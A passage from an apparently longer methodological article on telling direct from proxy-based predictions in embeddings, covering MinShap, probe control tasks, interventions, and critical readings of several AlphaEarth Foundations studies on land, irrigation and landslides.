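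The Shapley value averages a feature's contributions over every order in which the features can be added. MinShap, Zheng and Raskutti's method, takes the smallest of those contributions instead. In their three-feature chain, all the Shapley values are positive, but the smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so only $X_3$, the last feature before the target, counts as non-redundant.

In simulations with 20 features, MinShap selected more consistent sets of features than leave-one-out. In a mostly linear model, the average overlap between the sets from two simulations was 0.98 for MinShap and 0.71 for leave-one-out. Repeating leave-one-out on many subsamples raised its average overlap to 1.00 but took much longer. MinShap also takes a lot of compute because it fits a new model for each feature in each sampled order. For example, 50 orders of 128 latent dimensions require 6,400 models.

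MinShap's main assumption, that a feature which adds nothing to some group of features also adds nothing to any larger group, is doubtful for embeddings. Zheng and Raskutti derive it from the condition that the outcome does not influence the features. With embeddings, the outcome usually does influence them. For example, a tumour changes the scan from which the encoder computes its latent dimensions. The suppressor example, where one coordinate stores $g = t + c$ and another stores $c$, violates the assumption for this reason. On its own, $c$ explains nothing, so MinShap classifies it as redundant, but removing it reduces the explained variance from 100% to 50%.

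Both methods find redundant dimensions, but this alone doesn't show whether a prediction is direct. In encoding A, they correctly identify both $a$ and $b$ as indispensable, yet the prediction is indirect.

### Control tasks for probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a randomised-label control to check whether a probe has learned the task by itself. This can happen because a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn as well as on the representation it is given.

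For a continuous target, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target ten times, averages the resulting errors and computes

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real target}}{\text{error on the shuffled target}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the probe does no better than on shuffled data, and 1 means that it makes no errors.

When proxies exist, selectivity (the gap between the real and control scores) can be high even if the representation does not encode the property itself. In encoding A, selectivity is 72 points for a target that the embedding does not contain. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but that inference is unreliable in such cases.

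Shuffling the target only among examples with the same proxy values gives a much better control. The shuffled target still depends on $a$ and $b$, so a readout from any of the three encodings explains 72% of it. Selectivity is then 0 in A and 28 points in B and C. When the proxies are continuous and exact matches are rare, one can shuffle the remainders from the residual test and add them back to the predictions made from the proxies, as long as the remainders have a similar spread at all proxy values.

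*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The paper controlled for this by shuffling the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one language model and 0.263 for another, so they had picked up something besides position.

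Low selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on a control task that gave each distinct word a random part of speech, about 20 points below its score on the real task. That gap, its selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the study, but the paper's other comparisons suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that the representation can't help a probe learn random labels. A representation that identifies each word makes such labels much easier to memorise.

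### What the original network uses

Every test above measures what a readout can extract, but only an intervention on the network can show whether the network uses that information. Suppose the network that produced encoding C goes on to compute only $a + b$. A readout can still recover $t$ perfectly, but overwriting $u$ has no effect on the network's output.

*LEACE* describes one such intervention, which erases a concept at every layer of a language model to test how much the model's performance drops. The paper uses it to estimate how much language models rely on part-of-speech information.

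Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an Unknown Communication System by Latent Space Exploration and Causal Inference*, intervened on single latent dimensions without using SHAP values. They trained a generator on recordings of codas, the short series of clicks that sperm whales use to communicate. Five of its inputs were meant to encode meaningful properties, and the other 95 were random noise. For each of 2,500 noise vectors, they set one of the five inputs to a range of values while keeping everything else fixed, and measured the generated sound.

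One input, called bit 1, controlled the number of clicks. It also affected the spacing between clicks, but codas with more clicks tend to have closer spacing anyway. The researchers therefore compared spacing only among codas with the same number of clicks, and the effect remained. The reasoning is the same as for the matched pairs above, but the comparison is less clean. Bit 1 itself changes the number of clicks, so the codas compared across its settings may come from different noise vectors.

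Interventions can take a network outside the conditions it was trained for. In training, the five inputs were between −1 and 1, where their effects were entangled. The effects separated most clearly only at higher values, up to 12.5, where the sounds also became noisier. With an ordinary embedding, overwriting $t$ in encoding B without changing $a$ and $b$ can produce a combination that no real input would. Replacing $t$ with its value from another example with similar proxies avoids most of this problem.

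### An order for the tests

The cheap tests come first, because their results may make the others unnecessary.

1. List every plausible proxy, measure it as accurately as possible, and see how well the proxies alone predict the target. If they predict it almost perfectly, there is too little left over for any test to work with.
2. Compare the proxies alone with the proxies plus the embedding.
3. Run the residual test with cross-fitting, and use the shuffle within proxy levels as its control. If the result is near 0 and the target is reasonably well measured, the evidence favours indirect prediction, and the next two steps are optional.
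4. If the result is positive, look for missing or badly measured proxies, then check the readout on matched pairs.
5. Erase the proxies and refit a linear readout, as a check that makes different errors. Leave-one-out importance can then show which dimensions carry the additional information.
6. Intervene on the latent dimensions only if the claim is about what the original network uses.

Most of the tests give B and C the same result, because both contain the target in full. Leave-one-out importance and MinShap distinguish them when applied to every dimension, since $a$ and $b$ are redundant in B but not in C.

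| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the proxy-only baseline | 0 points | 28 points | 28 points |
| Residual test, explained share | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matched pairs ranked correctly | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed pairs ranked correctly | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Variance explained after erasing the proxies | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Conditional mutual information (target error variance 0.39) | 0 nats | 0.27 nats | 0.27 nats |
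| Leave-one-out importance of $a$, $b$ and the third dimension | 0.36, 0.36, 0 | 0, 0, 0.28 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.28 |
| MinShap of $a$, $b$ and the third dimension | 0.36, 0.36, 0 | 0, 0, 0.28 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.28 |
| Selectivity, ordinary shuffle | 72 points | 100 points | 100 points |
| Selectivity, shuffle within proxy levels | 0 points | 28 points | 28 points |
| Intervention on the third dimension | depends on the network | depends on the network | depends on the network |

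## What studies of real latent spaces show

AlphaEarth Foundations, a model from Google DeepMind, condenses a year of satellite and climate data about a 10-metre square of land into an embedding of 64 numbers. Google distributes these embeddings through its Earth Engine platform, so several research groups have analysed the same latent dimensions with different targets, readouts and importance measures.

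AlphaEarth is a useful test case because its main training sources are known. If readouts almost perfectly predict a quantity taken from those sources, but feature importance is still spread over many dimensions, the spread is poor evidence that the quantity has no representation. None of the five studies below infers indirect prediction from spread, but their results are relevant to that inference. Two of the five used SHAP.

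### Accurate predictions without a dedicated dimension

*Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence* (Rahman, 2026) compared the 64 AlphaEarth dimensions with 26 environmental variables, using 12.1 million samples from the continental United States. It used three importance measures, none of them SHAP: the rank correlation between each dimension and each variable; permutation importance, which is the loss of accuracy when a random forest receives shuffled values of one dimension; and the size of the gradients in a Transformer that predicted all 26 variables together.

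The forest explained more than 90% of the variance in 12 of the 26 variables, and the Transformer did so in 14. A follow-up by Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, gives only the figure of 14, which is probably the Transformer's.

The forest explained 96% of the variance in elevation, and a linear readout in the follow-up explained 98%. No single dimension comes close to this accuracy. The highest rank correlation between any dimension and any variable was 0.78, or 61% of the variance in ranks. Elevation was among AlphaEarth's training sources, so the prediction of elevation is very probably direct, even though it has no dedicated dimension.

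*Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from Moroccan farmland. The target was the average short-wave infrared reflectance of fields, which the Sentinel-2 satellites measure and AlphaEarth learned from. A ridge regression on all 64 dimensions explained 93% of the variance, but the best single dimension had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with the target. Both cases resemble encoding C, where the embedding contains the whole target but no single coordinate represents it.

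The dimensions with the strongest correlations are also shared between variables. In Rahman's data, dimension A57 correlates with annual precipitation (0.78), leaf area (0.76), dew point (0.74) and elevation (−0.70). Rahman and colleagues describe environmental information as "distributed across multiple correlated embedding dimensions". They take this to mean that groups of dimensions carry the physical signal together, and do not suggest that the model infers some variables from others.

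Correlations of this size do not show that AlphaEarth's axes match physical variables better than randomly rotated axes would. The first principal component of the embeddings, a gradient of moisture and vegetation, accounts for 17.6% of their variance. If a variable coincided exactly with this component, its correlation with the best-matching coordinate after a random rotation would still be roughly 0.8, because the component is large enough to dominate a few coordinates by chance. Rahman suggests that training organised the embedding along "physically coherent axes", but did not compare these axes with random rotations.

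Rahman also compiled a dictionary that lists the best-matching variable for each dimension. The correlations and the forest give the same variable for 11 of the 64 entries, compared with the two or three matches expected if both were choosing at random from the 26 variables. No entry is the same under all three measures, although the paper's abstract describes the strongest relationships as converging across all three.

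Such a dictionary can also assign too many dimensions to a target whose importance is spread across many of them. Based on the forest's importances, 14 dimensions were labelled urban, more than either hydrology or terrain, even though night-time lights and population density were among the worst-predicted variables. This may be because a diffuse target has some importance in every dimension. If one target's importance is all on a single dimension and another's is spread evenly over all 64, the second target is the best match for the other 63.

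### Training sources and unfamiliar variables

El Moussaoui and colleagues list the sources whose information AlphaEarth encodes. These sources include optical, thermal and radar images, an elevation model, laser measurements from space, ERA5-Land climate data, gravity measurements, land cover maps, and text from Wikipedia and a biodiversity database. The list can be used to sort Rahman's variables into groups, although it does not specify which climate variables AlphaEarth used.

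| Relation to the training sources | Variance explained by Rahman's random forest |
|---|---|
| A source contains the quantity or a close equivalent | air temperature 97%, elevation 96%, daytime surface temperature 96%, vegetation greenness 94%, evapotranspiration 90%, precipitation 83%, soil moisture 80% |
| The elevation source determines it, but only with the surrounding terrain | direction a slope faces 30%, upstream drainage 15% |
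| No listed source contains it | soil organic carbon at least 86%, night-time lights 58%, population density 56% |

(The figure for soil carbon combines two results. The forest explained more than 83% of its variance in regions left out of training, and this was three percentage points less than with random splits.)

Familiar variables mostly score higher, as expected if the embedding represents them directly. But a low score can have other causes. Rahman attributes the poor results for slope direction and drainage to resolution, since a kilometre-scale embedding contains little information about individual hillsides.

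Soil carbon is the best candidate for indirect prediction because it is not on the list of sources, readouts predict it well, and it shares dimension A40 with an obvious proxy, daytime surface temperature. A40 has a correlation of 0.78 with temperature and −0.78 with soil carbon. Rahman explains that organic matter decomposes faster in warm places.

The soil carbon values may themselves depend partly on such proxies. Rahman took them from OpenLandMap/SoilGrids, and Cheng, Zhu and Fan (2026), in *From Landslide Conditioning Factors to Satellite Embeddings*, describe SoilGrids values as machine-learning estimates. If the model behind those estimates used temperature, rainfall and terrain, as such models usually do, an embedding could predict the recorded soil carbon accurately without containing any information about the soil itself.

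The importance measures cannot confirm this, but Rahman's dataset could be used to test it. Because the dataset contains temperature, precipitation, vegetation and elevation for the same places, a residual test could check whether the embedding predicts the variation in soil carbon that these variables leave unexplained. Even a positive result might only mean that the soil map was made using other inputs that the embedding also represents.

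The amount of built-up land is the likely proxy for night-time lights and population density. Rahman already has all the data the chemists' covariance test needs, which is the predictions and the recorded values. If the model infers both variables from buildings, its predictions of the two should correlate more strongly with each other than the recorded values do.

### Directions that change from place to place

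A readout's weights define the direction in the embedding along which its prediction increases fastest. Rahman and colleagues tested whether this direction is the same everywhere. They fitted ridge regressions to the whole country, to five subregions, and to the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 500 places. Each set of neighbours typically spanned 25 to 50 km. They compared the weights from different scales by cosine similarity, without using SHAP.

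The local and national directions had little in common. Their similarity was 0.14 for precipitation, 0.21 for temperature, 0.28 for a vegetation index and 0.36 for elevation, compared with about 0.10 for two random directions in 64 dimensions. The readouts were still accurate. For precipitation, the national one explained 84% of the variance and the typical local one 93%.

Indirect prediction could cause this if different proxies vary in different places. Suppose $b$ is constant in one region and $a$ is constant in another. A readout from encoding A would use only $a$ in the first region and only $b$ in the second, so its direction would turn by 90 degrees. But a readout from encoding C would use $a$ and $u$ in the first region and $b$ and $u$ in the second. Its direction would also turn, by 64 degrees, even though the prediction is direct in both regions. Only a readout from encoding B,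 where the target has its own coordinate, would keep the same direction.

The changing directions are therefore evidence against a single stable direction for precipitation, but they are compatible with both direct and indirect prediction. Noise may also contribute to the changes, because each local readout fits 64 weights to only 100 examples. Rahman and colleagues propose that the embedding lies on a curved surface, but they also accept a simpler explanation, that physical processes vary from place to place and local readouts pick up the local correlations.

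A related experiment tested whether moving an embedding along a readout's direction led to a wetter or warmer place, judged by the nearest real embedding. A step of one standard deviation along the local direction changed the target property by only 0.007 standard deviations. Steps along local principal components changed it by 0.073, but they also changed other properties substantially.

This result is weak evidence about how AlphaEarth represents each property, including whether one can change without its correlates. The experiment scaled the step to the spread of nearby embeddings along the same direction. If they vary little in that direction, the step is short, and the nearest real embedding may be the starting one.

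The follow-up also measured how much the dimensions overlap. Their variance is equivalent to that of 13.3 equally important independent directions, yet only 47 of the 2,016 pairs have a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. If all the dimensions had equal variance, an effective dimensionality of 13.3 would require a typical correlation of about 0.25. The redundancy seems to come mostly from many weak correlations, so grouping near-duplicate dimensions before calculating an effective number would miss most of it.

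### Specialist and generalist dimensions

Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?*, looked for dimensions that help identify one type of land cover and dimensions that help identify several. In each of more than 130,000 experiments around the world, they trained a tree-based classifier to separate one of 11 land cover classes from the other ten within a small region. They ranked the dimensions by how much splitting on each one reduced the mixing of classes, a measure built into tree models and unrelated to SHAP. They then retrained the classifier on the top-ranked dimension, the top two, and so on up to 30.

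For each class, they recorded how many dimensions the classifiers needed on average to reach 98% of their performance with all 64. A dimension that made the final list for only one class is a specialist, and one that made several lists is a generalist. (They number the dimensions from A01 to A64, while Rahman uses A00 to A63, so the same label may refer to different coordinates in the two studies.)

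| Land cover | Dimensions needed | Specialists | Shared with other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mangroves | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Built-up | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Snow and ice | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tree cover | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Herbaceous wetland | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cropland | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Bare or sparse vegetation | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Grassland | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Moss and lichen | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Shrubland | 12 | 3 | 9 |

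(The paper does not state a total for snow and ice, but five dimensions on its published lists serve that class.)

Snow is plainly visible in satellite images, so an encoder hardly needs to infer it from anything else. Yet all five of its dimensions also help predict other classes, which would naturally be read as the clearest case of indirect prediction.

The overlap partly follows from the study's design. The 11 classes are mutually exclusive, so a dimension that separates snow from grassland can help identify both. With only two classes, the two tasks would be identical apart from swapped labels, so they would share every dimension. Shared dimensions in this study are therefore weak evidence that the classifier infers one class from another.

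Finding a specialist dimension also shows less than finding a dedicated one. Each experiment ranked the dimensions separately, so the result for water means that the best two dimensions in each region were enough, and these could differ between regions. Water's specialist, A64, was among the top two in only 14% of the water experiments, so most pairs left it out. This suggests either that many dimensions can substitute for one another or that different regions need different ones. By comparison, the generalist A03 was among the top two in 16% of the snow experiments.

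Benavides-Martínez and colleagues conclude that the embedding has a hierarchical structure. They describe specialists as the majority, but their tables list 20 specialists and 23 shared dimensions. These numbers are also close to what chance would produce. Suppose each class drew the number of dimensions it needs at random from the 64:

| Number of classes served | Dimensions found | Expected from random draws |
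|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 16 |
| One (specialists) | 20 | 24 |
| Two | 11 | 16 |
| Three | 9 | 6 |
| Four or more | 3 | 2 |

This does not make the individual assignments random, since each summarises thousands of experiments. But a mixture of specialists and generalists would appear even without a hierarchy in the embedding, so the mixture alone is not evidence of one.

The proposed meanings of the shared dimensions are also hard to test. For example, one dimension helps predict both mangroves and moss, and Benavides-Martínez and colleagues interpret it as vegetation adapted to extreme conditions. They first looked for a conceptual link between the classes and, if they found none, for places where the classes occur together. Most pairs of classes would probably have one or the other.

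The finding that a few dimensions are enough to recognise most land cover classes within a region is better supported. It is evidence against the information being spread thinly over all 64 dimensions, but it does not show whether any prediction is direct, because a few dimensions are also enough in encoding A.

### SHAP values for Moroccan farmland

El Moussaoui and colleagues used SHAP to study two correlated targets, land cover and irrigation. Field teams had surveyed 10,383 plots in six farming areas and recorded what was growing and how farmers irrigated it. The researchers sorted the plots into four land cover classes (bare soil, seasonal crops, trees, and trees with seasonal crops) and four irrigation classes (drip, flood, sprinkler and rain-fed). For each target, they trained an XGBoost model on the 64 latent dimensions, then averaged the absolute SHAP values.

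For irrigation, the three most important dimensions were A13, A47 and A35, with mean absolute SHAP values of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.06. Their scores on XGBoost's own importance measure, which is based on how much each split improves the model, were 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05. El Moussaoui and colleagues conclude that the model relied on a small subset of dimensions, and they describe the land cover attribution as "dominated by a limited number of latent dimensions".

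In the irrigation figures, importance seems to be spread more widely across dimensions. If XGBoost's importances add up to 1, as its normalised scores do, the top three dimensions account for only a quarter of the total. No other dimension can exceed 0.05, so the effective number of dimensions is between about 16 and 31.

Land cover is an obvious proxy for irrigation because, as El Moussaoui and colleagues note, farmers often use drip irrigation in orchards and flood irrigation for seasonal crops. But the top three dimensions for land cover were A56, A54 and A52, none of which is among the top three for irrigation. This is only slight evidence against the model predicting irrigation through land cover, because most of the importance lies outside the top three.

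The published counts allow a stronger test. Of the 8,373 plots with one of the four irrigation labels, 3,022 have the most common label, flood irrigation. A rule based only on the four land cover classes must give every seasonal crop plot the same irrigation type, so it can classify at most 3,022 of those plots correctly. Even if it also classified all 3,408 other plots correctly, its accuracy could not exceed 77%. With the embedding, XGBoost reached about 83% and TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, reached 85%.

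If the evaluated plots had these counts, the embedding must contain information about irrigation beyond the four land cover classes. This is the same argument as the proxy ceiling for chest X-rays. The prediction is direct relative to this short list of proxies, even though its SHAP attributions are spread over many dimensions.

A longer list could change that. A more detailed crop type might predict irrigation much better than "seasonal crop" does. Location is another likely proxy, because neighbouring farms often share a water supply. The evaluation held out individual plots or random groups of plots, not whole farming areas, so the model could identify an area from its climate and terrain and predict whatever irrigation is common there. El Moussaoui and colleagues cite another irrigation study in which models using AlphaEarth embeddings became much less accurate in new regions, which fits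 this explanation.

They also tested what the embedding contains without using SHAP. They summarised three years of monthly satellite measurements for each plot and predicted these summaries from the embedding, using ridge regressions and random forests. Averages over time were easy to predict, and the models typically explained about 90% of their variance. The month in which a measurement peaked was much harder to predict, with about 20% of the variance explained. They attribute this to the annual embeddings, which describe a plot's general condition better than its seasonal timing.

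The definition of the target may partly explain the low score, so the score doesn't establish that AlphaEarth lacks seasonal timing and that the readout guesses it from crop type. The peak is the highest value in a sequence of 36 months, so a small difference between two years can move it by 12 or 24 months. Suppose the highest peak is equally likely to fall in any of the three years, and the peak month varies between plots with a standard deviation of two months. If the target is the peak's position in the sequence, seasonal timing would then account for only 4% of the target's variance. A target based on the calendar month would be a fairer test.

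The SHAP values and the correlations also highlight different dimensions. In the study's table of representative results, the dimensions that best matched average greenness, moisture, infrared reflectance and radar signals were A49, A38, A30 and A25. None of these was among the top three by SHAP value for land cover or irrigation. A13, the top dimension for irrigation, had the strongest correlation with the month of peak greenness in the Landsat images. That correlation was only 0.30, so it only weakly suggests that the model uses seasonal timing to recognise irrigation.

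El Moussaoui and colleagues gained confidence because SHAP agreed with XGBoost's own importance measure. But both measures describe the same fitted model, so their agreement does not show that another readout would use the same dimensions.

They also do not specify which version of SHAP they used, which matters for these embeddings. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues note that every AlphaEarth embedding has a length of 1, so its squared coordinates add up to 1. Marginal SHAP combines coordinates from different places, which usually breaks this rule. If half the coordinates come from one place and half from another, their squares can add up to anything between 0 and 2. Because the constraint is exact, marginal SHAP values also depend on the readout's formula.

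### SHAP values for landslides

Cheng and colleagues also applied SHAP to AlphaEarth, to find which dimensions help predict landslides. They used records of 6,075 landslides in Nantou County in Taiwan, 7,542 in Hong Kong and 2,614 in part of Emilia-Romagna in Italy, with an equal number of sites without landslides. The readout was a vision transformer, a neural network that received the embeddings of an 11-by-11 grid of 30-metre-wide cells around each site.

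Cheng and colleagues ranked the dimensions by mean absolute SHAP value and published the top 15 for each area. Dimensions 15, 17 and 48 appeared in all three lists, and dimension 48 was in the top five each time. The researchers suggest that dimension 48 may carry a signal relevant to landslides in different regions, but they caution that a high SHAP value does not show what a dimension physically represents.

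If each area's list were a random draw of 15 from the 64 dimensions, the lists would share 0.8 dimensions on average, and three or more about 4% of the time. The overlap is therefore probably real, but it is modest, and most of the leading dimensions differ between areas.

These lists cannot show whether the predictions are direct, because they cover a single target and leave out 49 dimensions. The paper does not say what share of the total the top 15 account for. It also does not name the background data or explain how the SHAP values for the 121 grid cells were combined into one score per dimension.

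The accuracy comparison is more informative. Cheng and colleagues trained the same models on 14 conventional predictors of landslides, the natural proxies for the target, including elevation, slope, rainfall, rock type, vegetation and distance to roads. In Nantou, the proxies gave an AUROC of about 0.90, and the embedding gave about 0.99. Across all areas and models, the embedding improved the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.11. When the researchers kept nearby sites together in cross-validation, the embedding still did better in every case.

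Cheng and colleagues did not test the proxies and the embedding together. But because the embedding did better on its own, it very probably contains information that the 14 predictors lack. Some of that information could be better measurements of the same proxies. For example, the rainfall data for Nantou and Emilia-Romagna had a resolution of 8 km before the researchers resampled them to 30 metres. They acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect the wider range of information in AlphaEarth.

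The embedding may also encode signs of the landslide itself. For Nantou, the researchers paired a 2022 landslide inventory with 2022 embeddings. The Italian landslides happened in May 2023, and the embeddings summarise all of that year. A landslide usually strips away vegetation and leaves a scar that satellites can see. The model may therefore detect ground that has already slipped, but the map is meant to identify ground that might slip in future.

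The results for Hong Kong, which had the smallest improvement over the conventional predictors, fit this explanation. Its inventory covers 2000 to 2019, while the embeddings come from 2019, so many of the older scars would have grown over. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this mismatch in time may have contributed, but they consider the close match in Nantou and Italy an advantage and do not discuss visible scars. They also note that the three areas differ in other ways.

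If the model does detect scars, its prediction is direct in the sense used here, because a scar gives information about the recorded landslide that slope and rainfall do not. Repeating the Italian analysis with embeddings from 2022, before the scars existed, would show how much accuracy remains without them.
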